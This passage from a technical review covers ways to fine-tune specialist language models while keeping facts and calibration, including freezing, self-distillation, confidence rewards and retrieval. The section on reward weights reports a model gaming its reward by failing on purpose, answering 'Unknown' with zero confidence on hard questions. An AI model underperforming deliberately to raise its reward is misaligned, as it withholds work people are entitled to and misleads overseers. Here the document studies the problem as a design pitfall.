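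## Training methods that protect facts and calibration

Developers can also leave the training answers as they are and change how the model learns from them. The best method depends on whether they want to teach the model only a new style or new facts as well. A law firm may want its model to write like its partners without memorizing every case they cite, while a hospital may want its model to learn a new protocol.

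### Freezing layers to learn only the style

A developer who wants only the style can freeze some of the model's parameters during training. Kaplan and colleagues tried this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using the same 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts as in their main experiment. They trained either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Parts trained | Known facts in the training set | Unknown facts in the training set | Known facts outside the training set |
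|---|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward blocks | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Whole model | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Whole model, known facts only | 99.9% | – | 95.8% |

When fine-tuning changed only the attention blocks, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and kept most of the old ones. Accuracy on the known facts in the training set fell by about four points.

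Training only the last matrix of each feed-forward block also kept accuracy on old facts high, at 91.8%, because the model learned just 8.6% of the new ones. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training the whole attention block didn't protect old facts enough, so the researchers had to train only a single matrix within it. Developers can check whether they have frozen enough by testing the finished model on new facts from its training data. If it answers correctly, it has probably lost some old facts.

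Freezing may not stop a model from guessing, though. A model could learn to state an exact kidney limit for every drug without learning what any of those limits are. The test of freezing also covered only questions that the model could answer before training.

### Self-distillation for learning new facts

Freezing is no use to a hospital that wants its model to memorize a protocol, because it protects old facts by keeping new ones out. For such cases, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They first trained the model once through the known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

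L = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the usual loss on the training answers. L_distill is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the trained model's probabilities for each token. The weight λ was 1. The researchers also sharpened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, but the following example omits this step.

Suppose the teacher gives the invented town Bergadena a probability of 0.5 of being in Italy and 0.1 of being in Greece, and the training answer is Greece. Ordinary training raises the probability of Greece to nearly 1. With the extra term, the loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's prediction and the training answer, where Greece has a probability of 0.55 and Italy 0.25. Greece is now the most likely answer, but training stops raising its probability much sooner and so does less damage to the model's accuracy on questions about Milan.

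Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2. The model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary training. In the two larger models, accuracy on old facts ended at about 95%, compared with 85–86% in ordinary training. For facts that the main model could recall with only some prompts, accuracy fell from about 64% to 58% with self-distillation and to 43% with ordinary training.

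When the researchers used the starting model itself as the teacher, the model being trained learned new facts more slowly and did worse on old ones than with any other teacher they tried. This may be because the starting model hadn't learned the question format, which made the format harder to teach. The same could happen with an expert style, since a teacher that doesn't write like a physician would make the physician's wording harder to learn. A developer would probably have to create the teacher by training a model on expert-style answers whose facts the starting model already knows.

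### Why limiting weight changes does less

Limiting how far training can move the weights may be simpler. Kaplan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, and a distance penalty pulls them towards their values early in training. Elastic weight consolidation also pulls weights towards their early values, but it holds those that seem to matter more for old knowledge more firmly. The fourth method was LoRA. The table shows each method at its best setting.

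| Method | Old facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

LoRA offers only weak protection, even though it never alters the original weights. Each layer's output is the sum of the original part and LoRA's addition, so the addition can still change the answers to questions the model could already answer.

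Interference would explain why the penalties are weak. Each training step on Bergadena also disturbs what the model learned earlier about Milan. Halving the size of every step halves the damage per step, but it also halves the learning, so the model needs about twice as many steps. Self-distillation instead penalizes changes in the model's predictions, which determine whether it still answers "Italy".

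With a much stronger elastic weight consolidation penalty, the model kept 86.9% of the old facts but learned only 44.4% of the new ones. The method may do better with access to the pretraining data. The researchers didn't have it, so they estimated each weight's importance from a sample of known facts.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. A larger model then compared the models' answers with reference answers on 200 instructions. It chose the starting model's answer over the reference 38.8% of the time.

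| Method | Preferred answers | Factual accuracy before | Factual accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Attention blocks only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

Both methods protected factual accuracy, and only freezing seemed to make the answers less popular. But the factual test had just 229 questions, so the loss from ordinary fine-tuning is about six questions. The starting model's preference score varied between 37.8% and 39.8% from run to run, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead could easily be chance.

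Stopping sooner would also have avoided the drop in factual accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 86.9% accuracy after three of the five passes through the data, the highest figure in any run. However, the preference score, which developers are more likely to watch, peaked after the fourth pass, when factual accuracy had already fallen to 80.3%.

Both methods look promising for specialist models, but the evidence comes from short factual questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Alpaca's general instructions are a poor substitute for long answers by physicians or lawyers, which each contain many facts.

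### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can keep its facts and still be overconfident. The penalty that Wang and colleagues applied to known examples corrects internal confidence, and reinforcement learning can train a model's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

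R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about metformin's kidney limit. If it reports a confidence of 0.7, it earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.49. Reporting 1 would earn 1 or −1, an average of 0.40, and reporting 0.5 would average 0.45. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

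p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The remaining p² grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correct answers, and their accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other tests, including trivia and science questions, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46. The RLCR error is still large, so a model trained this way on general questions may need further correction before its confidence is useful in medicine.

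In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers first used supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of how to reason about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but significantly reduced accuracy in other subjects, which they suspect was due to forgetting.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weight on the Brier score also matters. With a weight of 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore earns more by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With a weight of 1 or less, an honest attempt never has a negative average reward.

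Tan and colleagues found this behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On hard questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy was 20.3% with a weight of 1 and 9.6% with a weight of 2. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the weight made no difference on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another. When they rewarded only calibration, accuracy was close to zero on every set.

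A newer comparison by Ma and colleagues suggests that even the correct weight can reduce accuracy somewhat. Training with RLCR instead of a reward for correctness alone lowered accuracy on AIME24 from 40.0% to 32.8%, but average accuracy across five mathematics tests fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%.

DCPO uses two separate rewards. The correctness reward affects only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence. The calibration reward compares the model's stated confidence partly with the share of its attempts at the same question that were correct, which is a steadier target than whether a single answer was right. DCPO's average accuracy was 60.8%, and its calibration error was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR.

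Supervised fine-tuning can teach a similar skill. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1-mini learned to report its confidence on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia. Calibration error then fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal ones. When the model also learned to judge which of two questions it was more likely to get right, both errors fell to 0.15. However, either kind of training worsened calibration on questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy hardly changed, probably because the model was trained on its own most common answers, which contained few facts new to it.

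These methods train a model to report its confidence as a number. A specialist model could report 40% confidence and still write like a physician who has no doubts, so developers would have to display the number prominently or train the model to match its wording to the number.

### Ranking answers by accuracy

Preference tuning can also protect facts if the preferred answer in each pair is the more accurate one. In direct preference optimization, the loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is

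L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂) / π₀(y₂))])

Here π₀ and π are the model's probabilities before and during tuning, β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss falls as y₁ becomes more likely relative to y₂, regardless of why y₁ was preferred.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes how to choose the pairs. The model writes ten answers to each prompt, and an automatic checker measures the share of each answer's claims that evidence supports. Training uses the pair with the widest gap in that share, if the gap exceeds 10 percentage points and the answers' lengths differ by no more than about 10%. Without the length limit, the preferred answers would usually be shorter, because leaving out doubtful claims makes an answer more accurate. The model would then learn to write very short answers.

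This approach suits an expert style because both answers come from the same model. If both sound like a physician, but one gives metformin's limit as 30 and the other gives 45, training can't reward the model for sounding more like a physician. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead starts from ordinary preference pairs and uses a simple factuality label for each answer to correct pairs in which the preferred answer is the less factual one.

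Training a model to prefer the more accurate of its own answers worked in Lin and colleagues' experiment with biographies. But the method depends on the checker that judges their accuracy, and automatic checkers can miss many medical errors.

### Leaving the facts to retrieval

Developers can also train a model to write like an expert and supply the facts when someone asks a question. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. If the drug label is in the prompt during training, the model may give "30" a probability of 0.95 before it is trained on the physician's answer. The "30" in that answer then adds only 0.05 to the loss, compared with 2.30 in the earlier example, so training does much less to encourage guessing.

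*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, retrieval-augmented fine-tuning. Each training example combines a question with one relevant document and several irrelevant ones, and the answer quotes the relevant document in its reasoning. The model learns to find the right passage and ignore the others.

According to *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026), earlier work found retrieval better than fine-tuning at adding knowledge, especially about obscure subjects, and a study of agriculture got the best results from combining the two. The table shows two more recent medical comparisons. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, on 1,273 exam questions. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented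 Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* scored hallucination in advice about care after surgery.

| Model | Exam accuracy | Hallucination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.4% | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 53.3% | 1.3 |
| Retrieval | 47.3% | 1.4 |
| Both | 51.4% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped in both studies. In the surgical study, retrieval helped about as much, and the three improved versions didn't differ significantly. In the exam study, retrieval did about as much harm as good. It corrected 156 of Gemma's answers and made 145 correct ones wrong. For MedGemma, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong.

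Buskila suggests several reasons, including that exam questions depend more on reasoning than on looking up facts and that the documents, explanations from another medical exam, weren't authoritative. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) provides some support for the second reason, finding that retrieval from textbooks significantly improved accuracy on the same exam. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 52.2% to 65.6%, but the researchers knew what kinds of questions were in the test and could choose documents to suit them.

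Retrieval and fine-tuning can work together. *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (2026) tested models on citing the correct section and subsection of Ontario's residential tenancy law. Retrieval supplied the right provision more often, and fine-tuning made the model better at selecting it. For example, if a search finds the right provision for 80% of questions and the model selects it in 75% of those cases, 60% of the citations are correct. Training the model to select it in 90% of those cases would raise the total to 72%, but only a better search could raise it above 80%.

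### Errors that retrieval leaves or adds

Retrieval doesn't guarantee accurate answers. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts examine answers to 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 retrieved passages contained information needed for the answer, and for 31% of the questions none did. With retrieval, the share of answers that experts rated as factual fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

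Some errors came from misreading a real source. GPT-4o's answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. Other errors came from the search. Llama's answer to a question about whether poison ivy is contagious included material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy.

Retrieval can also make a model leave out things it knows. When the search missed the evidence for an essential fact, Llama included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. The models also still invented references. About a third of Llama's references didn't come from the retrieved passages. The researchers checked some of these and, for 77% of them, couldn't confirm that the reference existed.

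Kim and colleagues then improved the search by rewriting each query and filtering out irrelevant passages. On five sets of medical questions, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 6.6 points compared with no retrieval. GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, scored 2.6 points lower with ordinary retrieval than with none, and 1.0 point lower with the improved search, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. Strong models may have already learned most of what common medical sources contain, so the passages would mostly distract them.

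Other studies report mixed results. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five general models on ten sets of medical questions and found that retrieval usually changed scores by no more than one or two points. With retrieval, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 82.8% to between 77.3% and 80.9%, depending on the documents. For open questions, the researchers measured similarity to reference answers, which is a poor guide to factual accuracy. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites one study in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations in answers about radiology contrast agents, and another in which it made two of three models less accurate on questions about preventive antibiotics.

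*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested eight retrieval systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. The hallucination rate depended heavily on the type of question and who was asking. Questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer hallucinations than those typical of citizens, who are also less likely to notice a mistake.

It is less clear whether specialist training helps a model use retrieved evidence. In the study with medical textbooks, specialist models used it better than general ones, but in Kim and colleagues' tests, MedGemma 27B benefited from it about as much as general models of similar accuracy.

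Most of these tests use public medical or legal knowledge, which a large model may have learned in pretraining. The case for retrieval is stronger for a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, which the model can't have learned in pretraining, but public tests rarely include such documents. Kim and colleagues therefore advise developers to test each system with and without retrieval on questions typical of its intended use, and to retest whenever the model, search method or documents change.
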